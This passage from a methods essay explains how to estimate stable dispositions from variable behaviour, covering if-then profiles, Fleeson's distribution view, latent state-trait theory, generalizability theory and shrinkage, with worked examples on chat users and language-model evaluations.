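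A correlation over five points is very imprecise, and one over three points is even more so. The evidence therefore comes from the group averages, not from any one child's figure. Those averages are moderate at best. Each profile used only part of the record, and if the Spearman-Brown formula roughly applies, doubling the record would raise the stability for verbal aggression from .47 to about .64. Estimating profiles therefore also depends on aggregation. The researchers averaged over many occasions within each situation, which took a great many hours of observation.

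The results refute the idea that all variation around a person's average is noise. Epstein could accept this and still hold that the average is the right summary for many purposes. Mischel and Shoda partly agree. They say that comparing people's overall levels may be the best first step, but that investigators who stop there ignore information about when and where people differ.

Krahe describes an experiment on helping in which Romer and colleagues found a similar pattern. They offered some participants course credit for helping and told others they would get none. Participants the researchers had classified as altruists helped more often without the reward, while those classified as receptive givers helped more often with it. Selfish participants helped much less than altruists in both conditions. Averaging the two conditions would separate the selfish participants from the altruists but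 blur the difference between altruists and receptive givers.

### Feeling consistent

Most people think of themselves and their friends as having consistent characters, although studies keep finding weak correlations across situations. In 1974, Bem and Allen proposed that a trait may matter to only some people, and that those who call themselves consistent on it are. In the Carleton data, however, students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than students who saw themselves as variable.

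The Carleton students who saw themselves as consistent did behave more steadily over time within the same type of situation. Diener and Larsen note that Mischel and Peake traced the belief in traits to this kind of stability. Mischel and Shoda later re-examined the data and found that these students had an average profile stability of nearly .5, while the other students' was negligible. So a student who says "I'm always like that" may mean that she is always late for breakfast and never late for class. The finding is suggestive, but it comes from dividing 63 students into two groups.

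### Choosing the situations

Mischel and Shoda explain profiles by how people interpret situations. Their theory describes personality as a network of interpretations, expectations, feelings, goals and skills. Different features of a situation activate different parts of this network. For example, someone who is sensitive to rejection may become upset whenever a partner is critical or inattentive, whether at home, at a party or on the telephone. A stable network can therefore produce very different behaviour across situations, and the differences will recur whenever the same features do.

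The theory also explains how a profile could help predict behaviour in a situation that nobody has observed before. If Ana starts using a telephone helpline, her average curtness with the chatbot is a weak guide to how she will behave. Her profile suggests that she will be curt when the helpline gives her wrong information, provided that a person's mistake means the same to her as a machine's. An investigator who misjudges this may predict her behaviour less accurately from the profile than from the average.

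Investigators therefore have to choose the right features of situations. Mischel and Shoda acknowledge that profiles will be unstable if the features matter to the researcher but not to the people under study. A defender of the view could then blame any unstable profile on a poor choice of situations, so no result would count against the view. The camp study is less vulnerable to this objection than most because a preliminary study identified the important features. Profiles also require longer records than averages do, because they need enough observations in every situation.

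Mischel held to this view for the rest of his career. In a retrospective essay, he wrote that researchers were finding consistency where earlier psychologists had not expected it, in "stable patterns of cross-situational variability" (Mischel, 2004).

### Repeated survey answers

A much larger dataset allows a similar division of variance, although it contains survey answers instead of observed behaviour. In Twin-2K-500, about 2,000 people answered more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and later answered some of the questions again. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analysed 49 of the repeated questions, typically answered about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question from every person's answer, and measured how much of the remaining variation persisted between the two rounds of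 answers.

They found that 61.2% of this variance was stable and 38.8% was noise. Of the 61.2 percentage points, 6.4 came from people's tendency to give higher or lower answers across all the questions. The other 54.8, about 8.5 times as much, came from lasting reactions to particular questions. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. Averaging the two answers would hide both preferences.

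This division affects prediction much as it did at Carleton. Ahn and colleagues gave a language model a description of each participant, based on other survey answers, and had it predict that person's answers. The model captured only about a tenth of the stable question-specific variance, while the participants' own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58%. It did far better on ten questions about support for government policies than on 29 others. This may be because the descriptions contained more relevant information about politics, but the researchers could not rule out that the model had failed to use information it had.

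The 8.5 ratio is weak evidence of how a single disposition affects behaviour. The questions cover many topics, and there is no reason to expect someone who gives high answers on one to give high answers on another. The small general part therefore partly results from averaging unrelated things. A broad disposition can even be counted in the question-specific part. Someone with firm conservative views would strongly support some policies and strongly oppose others, so her average could be close to everyone else's, and her political leaning would then count as a set of reactions to particular questions. People may also repeat an answer because they remember it, and it is easier to answer a question the same way twice than to behave the same way twice.

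The survey, which had far more people than the Carleton study, shows that lasting individual differences can be large and still almost disappear from an average. The Carleton measures are a better guide to the behaviour of people who differ on one trait. In those measures, the specific part is two and a half to four times as large as the general part.

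## The view that a disposition is a distribution of states

An average doesn't show how much a person's behaviour varies, and an if-then profile requires many observations in every situation. In *Towards a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), the psychologist William Fleeson defines a trait as a person's whole distribution of states, so both the average and the variation around it are part of the disposition. On this view, a person's extraversion is how often she acts at each level from very shy to very outgoing.

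A distribution has a mean, a spread and a shape. The spread is the standard deviation of a person's states around that person's own mean. The shape includes skew, which is positive when someone is usually quiet but has occasional loud evenings, and kurtosis, which is high when someone is mostly close to the mean but sometimes far from it. A user who is mildly curt every day and a user who is friendly on most days but extremely curt on a few may have the same average curtness and very different distributions.

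### Reports from everyday life

Fleeson tested the idea with experience sampling, in which people report on their lives several times a day. In three studies lasting two to three weeks, participants rated their behaviour during the previous hour from 1 to 7 on each of the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect). *An Intraindividual Process Approach to the Relationship Between Extraversion and Positive Affect* (Fleeson, Malanos and Achille, 2002) describes an overlapping sample, in which 46 students answered questions on hand-held computers every three hours from noon to midnight for 13 days. The researchers excluded four students who gave fewer than 20 valid reports.

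*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) reports that the typical participant acted at nearly every level of every trait within two or three weeks. People's behaviour varied about as much as their emotions did, and the spread of a typical person's behaviour was larger than the standard deviation of people's averages. More than half of the variance in single reports therefore lay within people.

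In other samples, the variance is split more evenly. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, the ICCs for Big Five states ranged from .48 to .58, so about half the variance lay within people. In a ten-day study of older adults, *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, the between-person share was .54 to .67 for trait-related experiences and .31 to .55 for behaviours. The split depends on whom investigators study and what they ask about, so the variance within people isn't always larger than the variance between them.

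### Why variable people have stable averages

In Fleeson's studies, single reports from the same person correlated only weakly, but the averages for two different weeks typically correlated at about .9. A worked example shows that both results can come from the same data.

Suppose people's lasting levels of extraversion have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the seven-point scale, and each person's reports have a standard deviation of 1.0. The ICC is .36 / (.36 + 1.00), or about .26, so nearly three-quarters of the variance lies within people. With five reports a day, a weekly average combines 35 reports, and the variance of its unstable part is 1/35, or about .029. The weekly average's reliability is therefore .36 / (.36 + .029), or .93, which is the correlation we should expect between two weeks' averages.

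If two people's lasting levels are 0.6 apart and their reports follow a bell curve, the more extraverted person will act more extraverted in only about 66% of randomly chosen pairs of moments, but will have the higher weekly average about 99% of the time. This assumes that the reports are independent, but reports from the same evening may not be.

Fleeson concluded that both sides of the person-situation debate were right and had nothing left to argue about. He is right about single acts and long averages, but a stable weekly average doesn't show whether people are consistent across situations, which is what Mischel and Peake asked. Fleeson himself thinks the most talkative people at a party are probably not the most talkative in a seminar.

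### Spread as a disposition

Stable means are equally consistent with Epstein's view. The distribution view adds that people also differ reliably in how variable they are. When Fleeson compared two halves of each person's record, he found that individual differences in spread, skew and kurtosis were stable too. The table shows how stable means and spreads were from one week to the next in the study of older adults, for three kinds of experience.

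| Experiences related to | Between-person share of variance | Stability of means | Stability of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | .67 | .96 | .69 |
| Extraversion | .63 | .95 | .82 |
| Openness | .54 | .93 | .67 |

Spreads may look less stable than means partly because people differ less in them, which makes the differences harder to measure. In this sample, the standard deviation between people was 0.80 to 1.17 for means but 0.36 to 0.43 for spreads. In the worked example, a spread of 1.0 estimated from 35 reports would have a standard error of about 0.12. If people's true spreads had a standard deviation of 0.2, estimates from two separate weeks would correlate at about .73 even if nobody had changed.

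A stable spread could also come from the way people use a rating scale. Someone whose average is near the top has little room to vary upwards, so their spread partly repeats information in the mean. According to *How Stable, Really?*, Fleeson and Gallagher found in 2009 that people's spreads correlated negatively with their levels of the trait. Some people may also choose extreme numbers whatever the question, which would help explain why, in the 2001 studies, people whose distribution had a particular feature on one trait tended to have it on others.

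Fleeson had some evidence that spread reflects more than a habit of answering. He found that people whose extraversion changed more with the time of day and the number of other people present had wider spreads. This suggests that part of the variation is a response to circumstances. However, a person who exaggerates every rating would also seem to react more strongly to circumstances, so the result doesn't fully rule out a habit of answering.

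Ordinary questionnaires don't measure spread. *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* warns that two people with different spreads may choose the same answer because that answer describes the centre of both their distributions. It proposes having respondents mark a lower and an upper limit instead of a single point.

How steady people are also affects how well a single level describes them. Biesanz, West and Graziano (1998), in *Moderators of Self-Other Agreement*, had 102 students rate themselves on three occasions at least a week apart, and had friends and parents rate the students too. For conscientiousness, self-ratings correlated with the others' ratings at .34. Agreement was clear among students whose pattern of answers was one standard deviation more stable than average, but not significant among those one standard deviation less stable. However, the researchers measured the stability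 of answers across adjectives, which differs from Fleeson's spread.

A distribution still does not show which behaviour occurred in which situation. In the first three weeks, Ana and Ben had the same average curtness and similar spreads across the four situations (0.88 and 0.78), although their if-then profiles were nearly opposite.

Like a count of acts, a distribution describes behaviour without explaining it. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2014), in *Whole Trait Theory*, therefore give traits a descriptive part, which is the distribution, and an explanatory part, which is the set of social-cognitive mechanisms that produce the states. These mechanisms include how people interpret a situation and what they want from it, which brings the theory close to Mischel and Shoda's. Predicting behaviour in new circumstances requires studying the mechanisms as well as the distribution.

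### Different people or different circumstances

A person's average behaviour could be stable simply because their circumstances are. A student who spends every evening in a bar will probably report more extraverted behaviour than one who works alone at night, even if both would act the same way in the same place. Self-reports are also a problem because people's feelings about their behaviour may vary more than the behaviour others can see.

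Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, addressed both problems. They brought 97 people into a laboratory for 20 hour-long sessions each, and 183 observers rated their behaviour. The researchers controlled the environment, so differences between the participants' usual surroundings could not explain differences in the laboratory. The features of people's distributions still correlated at about .80, so the participants were responsible for much of the stability. The observers' ratings also showed that most of the variation was within people, so this variation did not exist only in self-reports.

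We can roughly check whether these two findings fit together. If the .80 is the correlation between averages over ten sessions and averages over ten others, the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse gives a correlation of .29 between single sessions. Differences between people would then account for less than a third of the variance in one hour of behaviour, even though the ten-session averages were quite stable.

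The experiment rules out people's circumstances as the only source of stable averages, but circumstances may still contribute outside the laboratory. In *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?*, the variety in people's lives accounted for some of the differences between their distributions. But *Construal and Contact* reports ICCs of .11 to .25 for how people perceived their situations, well below those for their behaviour. People seem to differ less consistently in the situations they meet than in how they act, although even small lasting differences in circumstances can affect an average over many weeks.

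Whether an investigator should remove the effect of circumstances depends on the purpose. Someone who regularly chooses lively company will probably keep doing so, so an average of her everyday behaviour is useful for predicting an ordinary week. To predict how she will behave in a job where she can't choose her company, it is better to compare her with other people in the same situations.

### Telling states from errors

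In most experience-sampling studies, the within-person share of variance includes measurement error as well as real changes in behaviour. The same is true of the 72–74% within-person share found in the research on Reddit posts that Harry and Feng (2026) cite in *Personas Are Not People*. Bader, Columbus and colleagues write in *Developing, evaluating, and interpreting personality state measures* that researchers usually measure personality states with ad hoc scales.

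Rolf Steyer and his colleagues developed latent state-trait theory to separate the two. "Latent" means that investigators infer a quantity from scores instead of observing it. As *Level-specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state-trait theory* sets it out, the theory divides a score Y, from measure i on occasion t, in two steps:

Yᵢₜ = τᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

τᵢₜ = ξᵢₜ + ζᵢₜ

The latent trait ξ, the state deviation ζ and the measurement error ε correspond to t, s and e in the earlier equation x = t + s + e. The trait is the stable level, and the state deviation includes effects of the situation and of how the person reacts to it. The latent state τ is the person's actual level on that occasion. Unlike t, ξ has an index for the occasion, because the revised theory allows the trait to change over time.

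The theory describes the quality of a measure with three coefficients:

consistency = Var(ξ) / Var(Y)

occasion specificity = Var(ζ) / Var(Y)

reliability = consistency + occasion specificity

In this theory, consistency means the share of variance that lasts over time, not consistency across situations. Reliability is broader than the usual measure of stable differences between individuals, because it also counts real but temporary differences. A good questionnaire about mood may therefore have high reliability even though its scores hardly correlate from one month to the next. *Operational method of reliability and content-validity analysis* makes this point about any characteristic that depends strongly on the situation.

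With only one measure on each occasion, an investigator can't separate ζ from ε. If a user scores as curt on Monday and polite on Friday, her behaviour may have changed or one score may be wrong. A second measure on each day helps because both measures reflect her actual behaviour that day but have separate errors.

Suppose raters A and B each judge how curt 200 users were in one conversation on Monday and another on Friday. Each of the four sets of scores has a variance of 1.00, and the table gives the covariances between them.

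| | A, Monday | B, Monday | A, Friday | B, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Monday | 1.00 | .70 | .31 | .29 |
| B, Monday | .70 | 1.00 | .28 | .32 |
| A, Friday | .31 | .28 | 1.00 | .70 |
| B, Friday | .29 | .32 | .70 | 1.00 |

Scores from different days share only the trait, so the trait variance is the average of the four covariances between days, which is .30. Scores from the same day share both the trait and that day's state. Their covariance is .70, so the state variance is .70 − .30 = .40, and the remaining .30 is error. The consistency of one rating is .30, its occasion specificity is .40 and its reliability in this theory is .70.

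This division of the variance shows that adding days would help more than adding raters. If a great many raters judged the Monday conversation, the error would almost vanish from their average, but the effect of Monday's mood would remain. The share of variance from lasting differences would rise from .30 to at most .30/.70, or .43. One rating from each of two days would raise it to .30 / (.30 + .20 + .15), or .46.

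*Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* uses the same calculation. The children did a task in which they had to hold back a response on 14 trials, and the researchers treated the first seven and the last seven of these as two measures. The sample was too small for structural equation modelling, a common way to fit the theory to data. The researchers cite evidence that the simpler method gives nearly unbiased estimates with as few as ten people. Such estimates are about right on average across many studies, but an estimate from any one group of ten could still be far off.

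What counts as error depends on the choice of measures. If two raters score the same messages and one misreads a joke, the misreading counts as error, but a brief outburst does not, because both raters see it. If the measures are the two halves of a conversation, an outburst in one half counts as error even though it happened. A rater may also judge some users too harshly every time, and this lasting bias can look like part of the trait. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* describes models that estimate such lasting method effects separately and exclude them from consistency.

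### From groups to individuals

Peter Molenaar, and later Fisher and colleagues in 2018, objected that relationships found by comparing people need not describe how any one person changes. The relationships between people and within a person are certain to match if a process is ergodic, meaning that statistics for many people at one moment equal those for one person over many moments. This requires everyone to vary in the same way around the same mean, and both the mean and the pattern of variation to stay constant over time. Few psychological processes are likely to meet these conditions.

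Suppose an investigator records the length of three users' messages and rates their irritability from 0 to 10 on a good day and a bad day.

| User | Good day | Bad day | Average irritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 20 words, irritability 6 | 30 words, irritability 7 | 6.5 |
| David | 50 words, irritability 4 | 60 words, irritability 5 | 4.5 |
| Elena | 80 words, irritability 2 | 90 words, irritability 3 | 2.5 |

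Users who write longer messages are less irritable than other users, but each user writes longer messages when irritated. An investigator who only compared users with each other might think that Elena was least irritable when she wrote her longest messages, but she wrote them on her bad day.

McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) raise a similar problem about experiments in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*. They ask how many participants a claim such as "Participants judged X as morally worse than Y" represents. If three out of ten people rate X five points worse than Y and the other seven rate Y one point worse than X, X is 0.8 points worse on average, although most participants rated Y worse.

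One reply is that most conclusions don't need strict ergodicity, and that researchers can test whether a particular relationship also holds within people. Fleeson and colleagues did this for extraversion and happiness. More extraverted people tend to be happier, with correlations typically between .10 and .70. In the experience-sampling study, each participant was also happier when acting extraverted than when acting introverted, although some theories imply that acting extraverted should mainly benefit people who are already extraverted, because it suits them. The researchers found the same relationship in weekly reports over ten weeks, and in an experiment that told people how to act during a ten-minute discussion. They had to observe individuals to learn that the relationship found across people also held within them.

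Estimating someone's mean doesn't require ergodicity. In a strictly ergodic population, everyone would have the same long-run mean, so there would be no lasting differences to estimate. The averages for Carla, David and Elena are correct even though the relationship between length and irritability reverses.

The objection matters when an investigator uses a group's statistics to judge how precise one person's mean is. With 20 independent reports, the standard error of the mean is 0.11 for someone whose reports have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.34 for someone whose reports have a standard deviation of 1.5. A single reliability coefficient for the whole group would make the two means look equally precise.

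A group's average can also stay the same while its members change. For example, half the group might become more patient over a year while the other half becomes less patient. An investigator would have to look at the individual records to notice.

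## How to spread observations and compute an estimate

Epstein wanted to average over situations as well as occasions, while Mischel and Peake wanted to keep situations apart. The right approach for a particular record depends on what the investigator wants to draw conclusions about. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced in 1963, requires the investigator to state this first, and then provides a way to work out how many observations to make and where to make them.

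### Facets and variance components

The object of measurement is whatever the investigator wants to tell apart, usually people. A facet is a set of similar conditions under which someone could observe them, such as situations, occasions or raters. A variance component is the amount that one source of variation adds to the variance of single observations.

Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, uses a made-up example in which people write essays on several topics and every rater scores every essay.

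| Source of variation | What it means | Component |
|---|---|---|
| People | Some people write better overall | .25 |
| Topics | Some topics are harder for everyone | .06 |
| Raters | Some raters are stricter with everyone | .02 |
| People × topics | The order of the writers changes with the topic | .15 |
| People × raters | The order of the writers changes with the rater | .04 |
| Topics × raters | Raters are stricter on some topics than on others | .00 |
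| Remainder | Everything else | .12 |

Suppose each person writes on three topics and two raters score the essays. Averaging the scores divides every component that involves topics by three and every component that involves raters by two. The remainder involves both, so it is divided by six. The component for people stays at .25.

How much of the rest counts as error depends on the decision. A relative decision ranks people, for example to admit the ten best writers. A hard topic lowers everyone's score equally, so only errors that change the ranking matter. These add up to .09, and the reliability is .25 / (.25 + .09), or .74. An absolute decision compares each person with a standard, such as a pass mark. A hard topic or a strict rater can make someone fail, so the error rises to .12 and the reliability falls to .68.

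The investigator must also decide which facets are random and which are fixed. A facet is random if its conditions are a sample from a larger set and the conclusions should hold for the whole set. It is fixed if the investigator cares only about the conditions in the study. If these three topics are the only ones that matter, being good at them is part of what the investigator wants to measure. The people × topics variance then moves from the error to the numerator of the reliability coefficient, and the reliability for ranking people rises from .74 to .88. The essays and scores are the same, but the investigator can no longer say how anyone would do on a fourth topic.

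Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no single definition of a repeated measurement is universally correct. They describe an investigator who wants to know whether a ranking would hold with other questions on another day, but calculates reliability from a single sitting. That figure leaves out differences between days and will probably be too high. *Beyond classical metrics* (2026) avoids this confusion by defining separate coefficients for consistency over trials, over occasions, and over both at once.

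In these terms, Epstein treats situations as a random facet, while Mischel and Shoda count a person's lasting deviation in each situation as part of the result.

### Dividing a limited number of observations

Suppose an investigator observes everyone in the same n situations, on m occasions in each. For ranking people on their general level,

reliability of the mean = Vp / (Vp + Vps/n + Ve/(nm))

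Vp is the variance of people's general levels, which are their long-run averages over all situations of the relevant kind. Vps is the variance of people's lasting deviations from those levels in particular situations, which an if-then profile describes. Ve is the variance of everything else, including passing moods, chance and scoring errors. Each person has nm observations in total.

More observations in the same situation reduce only the last term, while more situations reduce the last two. The table uses components of .08 for Vp, .21 for Vps and .71 for Ve, which are approximate values derived from the correlations between single observations in the Carleton study.

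| Situations | Observations in each | Total | Vps/n | Ve/(nm) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | .210 | .007 | .27 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | .042 | .142 | .30 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | .042 | .007 | .62 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | .011 | .036 | .63 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | .011 | .007 | .82 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | .002 | .007 | .90 |

One hundred observations in a single situation give a reliability of .27, which is lower than the reliability from one observation in each of five situations. Unlimited observations in that single situation would raise it only to .28. One observation in each of twenty situations gives .63, and a hundred observations spread over the same twenty give .82.

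The hundred observations in one situation still give a reliable estimate of behaviour in that situation. If the investigator treats the situation as fixed, Vps is added to Vp in the numerator and the reliability is (.08 + .21) / (.08 + .21 + .007), or .98. This is why the librarian's best evidence was the student's own record of returning books.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the right answer here only when each observation comes from a new situation, because then both kinds of error shrink together. It gives the wrong answer when an investigator adds conditions on one facet but not another. In Brennan's example, the formula gives an increase in reliability from .74 to .85 when the number of essay topics is doubled. The correct figure is .82, because there are still only two raters and they still rank the writers differently.

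The advantage of adding situations depends on Vps being large, and the Carleton sample was small. *Enhancing the Predictive Potential of Personality* (Putka, Fleisher and Beatty, 2015) found a similar pattern using an online questionnaire that asked more than 2,000 people how they behaved in different types of situation. Most of the differences between people in how they expressed a trait came from interactions between the person and the type of situation. These are self-reports, but they suggest that Vps is also large outside one college.

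New situations may also cost more than repeated observations. An investigator who tests people or models has to write each new task, while running an old one again may be nearly free. If setting up a situation costs c times as much as making one observation, the best number of observations in each situation is

m = √(c × Ve / Vps)

With the components above, m is about 2 if a new situation takes as many resources as one observation, and about 6 if it takes as many as ten. Repeating a situation is more useful when Ve is large compared with Vps.

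The relative influence of prompts and repeated sampling also differs between behaviours of the same models. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the output was, and repeated sampling from the same model accounted for 11%. For fluency, which in creativity research usually means the number of ideas, prompts accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. Estimating how original a model generally is therefore requires many prompts. For ranking models that all receive the same prompts, the main concern is whether their order changes from one prompt to another.

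### Why turns are not separate observations

The m in the formula is the number of occasions. Turns in the same conversation (single messages from the user or replies from the model) should not count as separate occasions, because they are not independent. The conversation's mood and history affect them all. If a chatbot misunderstands a request in the second turn, for example, the user may be curt for the next eight.

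Suppose each turn has a variance of V around the user's own long-run level, and any two turns in the same conversation correlate at ρ. The sum of m turns then has m variances of V and m(m − 1) covariances of ρV. Dividing by m squared gives the variance of the conversation's average:

variance of the average = (V/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the turns were independent, the variance would be V/m. The second factor, the design effect, is the ratio of the actual variance to V/m. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the number of independent turns that would be equally informative.

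With ten turns per conversation and a correlation of .5 between turns in the same conversation, the design effect is 1 + 9 × .5 = 5.5. A record of 200 such conversations has 2,000 turns, but provides about as much information as 2,000 / 5.5 = 364 independent turns. An investigator who treated all 2,000 turns as independent would report a standard error less than half the correct size.

| Turns in each of 200 conversations | Total turns | Equivalent independent turns |
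|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 267 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 364 |
| No limit | – | 400 |

However long the conversations are, 200 of them can't provide more information than 400 independent turns. Finding another 200 conversations and coding one turn from each would be more useful than coding every turn of the first 200.

The correlation in this formula must come from deviations around each user's own level. If an investigator calculates it from the raw scores of many users, it will also include the lasting differences between users that the investigator wants to find. The formula also assumes that any two turns in a conversation are equally alike. Neighbouring turns are probably more alike than distant ones, so the true loss depends on how quickly the similarity decreases as turns get further apart.

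### Pulling estimates towards the group

The obvious estimate of a user's disposition is the user's own average. If the record is short, though, a user with a very high average has probably also been unlucky, and the next few conversations will tend to be closer to normal. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the group mean:

shrunken estimate = group mean + reliability × (individual's mean − group mean)

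Suppose an investigator rates curtness from 0 to 10, the group mean is 4, and a single conversation has a reliability of .20. Farid averages 7 over five conversations. His average has a reliability of .56, so his estimated curtness is 4 + .56 × 3 = 5.7. Grace averages 6.5 over fifty conversations. Her average has a reliability of .93, so her estimated curtness is 4 + .93 × 2.5 = 6.3. Grace is therefore more likely to be the curter person, despite her lower average.

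Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate across the group as a whole. If the variance of a single conversation is 1, as in the earlier examples, shrinkage lowers the typical error of a five-conversation average from .40 to .30.

The same idea works for behaviour that either happens or doesn't. Suppose that, on average, users reword their request and try again after 20% of refusals. An investigator can describe how this rate varies between users with a beta distribution, which covers proportions from 0 to 1 and has two parameters. Beta(2, 8) has a mean of .20 and counts for as much as ten earlier observations, two with a rewording and eight without. It is the prior, meaning what the investigator believes about a user before seeing that user's record.

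If a user then rewords after six of ten refusals, each in a separate conversation, the investigator adds these counts to the prior and gets Beta(8, 12). The estimated rate is

(2 + 6) / (10 + 10) = .40

The estimate is .40, halfway between the user's own rate of .60 and the group's rate of .20, which is what the shrinkage formula gives with a reliability of .50. Its 95% interval is still wide, from about .20 to .62. If the user rewords after 60 of 100 refusals, the estimate rises to 62/110, or .56, and the prior has little effect.

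These calculations assume that the ten refusals are independent. If they all came from one conversation and correlated at .5, they would count as only about 1.8 independent observations, and the estimate would be roughly .26.

In the example with five conversations per user, shrinkage tends to increase the error for users whose true level is more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the group mean. If levels follow a bell curve, that is about 9% of users. A user whose true rate of rewording after refusals is 80%, and who rewords in eight of ten observed cases, gets an estimate of only .50. Shrinkage also underestimates good qualities, such as patience or consideration, in users who have unusually high levels of them.

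Part of this problem comes from the shape of the prior. Beta(2, 8) gives a rate above .80 a probability of only about 2 in 100,000. Suppose instead that 95% of users reword after 15% of refusals and the other 5% do so after 80%. The average rate is .18, close to the earlier one. But a user who rewords after six of ten refusals has a 79% chance of belonging to the smaller group, and that user's expected rate is .66 instead of .40. An investigator should therefore check whether users' rates form a single cluster before choosing a prior.

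When groups have different priors, two users with the same record can get different estimates. Suppose the investigator gives security researchers a prior of Beta(5, 5) because they reword about half the time. A security researcher with six rewordings in ten gets an estimate of .55, while another user with the same record gets .40. This is sensible for forecasting how many rewordings a company will see next month. It is much harder to defend if the estimate decides whether someone keeps an account, since the difference comes only from how others in each group behave. In that case the investigator should at least report the user's own rate and the number of observations beside the shrunken estimate. Collecting more observations is better still, because it reduces the influence of any prior.

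### A procedure for conversational data

Suppose an investigator has chat records from several hundred users and wants to know which of them are generally curt. Before reading the records, the investigator should first define curtness by listing the acts that count and giving examples of acts that don't. The investigator should also decide whether to rank users or compare each with a standard, and which facets to treat as random.

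The next step is to sample situations. The investigator might list kinds of situation, such as wrong answers, refusals, requests for more detail and small talk, and draw several conversations of each kind for every user, some early in the record and some late. Taking only each user's most recent conversations would be a mistake, because users choose what to talk about. Someone who mainly asks for help with faulty code will meet more wrong answers than someone who asks for recipes, and may look curter for that reason alone.

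The data should include two or more conversations in the same kind of situation for at least some users. Otherwise, a lasting reaction to wrong answers can't be distinguished from one bad day. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) describes a similar limit in a study of how AI systems respond to consumer complaints. Two language models each rewrote every complaint once in each of 36 writing styles, so Priest couldn't fully separate the effect of a style on a particular complaint from the effect of the exact words in that version.

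The coders, whether people or judge models, should not know whose messages they are reading. The investigator can remove names and account details and mix conversations from different users. If a coder remembers that Ana was rude on Monday, her ambiguous message on Friday may also look rude, making her seem more consistent than she is. Blind coding doesn't remove a bias that affects every user's messages in the same way. Two coders should rate at least part of the sample, and the investigator should assign coders at random so that no user's whole record depends on one of them.

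The investigator can then fit a mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates several sources of variation at once and can handle unequal numbers of observations. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* describes how researchers use such models to estimate the components in generalizability theory. For the chat records, a suitable model is

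score = overall mean + effect of the situation + user's general level + user's deviation in that situation + deviation of that conversation + deviation of that turn

The situation effect serves the same purpose as scoring Ana and Ben relative to other users in the same situation. The variance of users' general levels is Vp, and the variance of their deviations in particular situations is Vps. The last two terms make up Ve, and separating them accounts for the resemblance between turns. For yes-or-no behaviour, the investigator can use a logistic version of the model, which predicts probabilities.

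A mixed model also applies shrinkage, at two levels. It pulls each user's general level towards the group and each user's behaviour in a particular situation towards that user's general level. An investigator can therefore report both the average that Epstein wanted and the profile that Mischel and Shoda wanted. If the investigator is interested in those specific situations, they should be a fixed facet. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang) is a tutorial on such designs.

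The investigator can check the model's reliability estimate by splitting the record in half, but must keep all the turns of a conversation in the same half. Suppose each user has twenty conversations of ten turns, and the variance of single turns is .10 between users, .45 between a user's conversations and .45 between turns within a conversation. If the investigator separates odd turns from even turns, the halves correlate at .96, because both contain turns from every conversation and so share the variation between conversations. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of .98 for the whole record. If the investigator splits by conversation, the halves correlate at .67 and the formula gives the correct reliability, .80.

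Every estimate should come with an interval. Investigators commonly get one with the bootstrap, in which they draw many new samples from the data at random, with replacement, and recalculate the result each time. For one user's average, they should draw whole conversations, not single turns. Priest similarly drew whole complaints, so that all the versions of a complaint stayed together. For the reliability of a group's scores, they should draw whole users.

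The interval can be so wide that the estimate is almost useless. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether differences in safety between models would hold with other benchmarks and other scaffolds (the software around a model). With five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds, the estimated reliability was .25, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to .88, so the models' ranking could mostly hold elsewhere or be pure noise.

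An interval from one analysis also leaves out the uncertainty due to choices that were held fixed, such as the judge model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends averaging over such choices or reporting how much the result changes with them. For the chat records, the investigator could repeat the coding with a second judge model and report both results.

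### Models and prompts as facets

A language model can be the object of measurement in one study and a facet in another. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that chatbots recommend, measures differences between prompts and treats models and repeated queries as facets. Its formula shows whether an audit needs more models or more repetitions.

Hardy and Kim (2026) treated both models and prompts as facets in *Knowledge without Wisdom*. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils had learned. The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variance in the errors and the choice of prompt for about 2%, but the interval for prompts ran from 0 to 58%. Hardy and Kim take this as a sign that prompts occasionally cause large errors. However, an estimate from a few prompting methods would have a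 wide interval anyway.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) shows most clearly how to divide observations. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations. The questions came in five prompt formats, including a choice between two outcomes and a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another. Each model went through every combination five times. Three models left too many gaps in the data, so the main analysis covers the other five.

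The object of measurement was a model's profile, meaning how its preferences among the outcomes differ from those of other models. In the formula, Vp is then the variance component for these profiles (.028), Vps is the component for changes in them from one format to another (.196), and Ve is the remainder (.328).

| Prompt formats | Repetitions of each | Answers per outcome | Reliability of the profile |
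|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | .05 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | .35 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | .38 |
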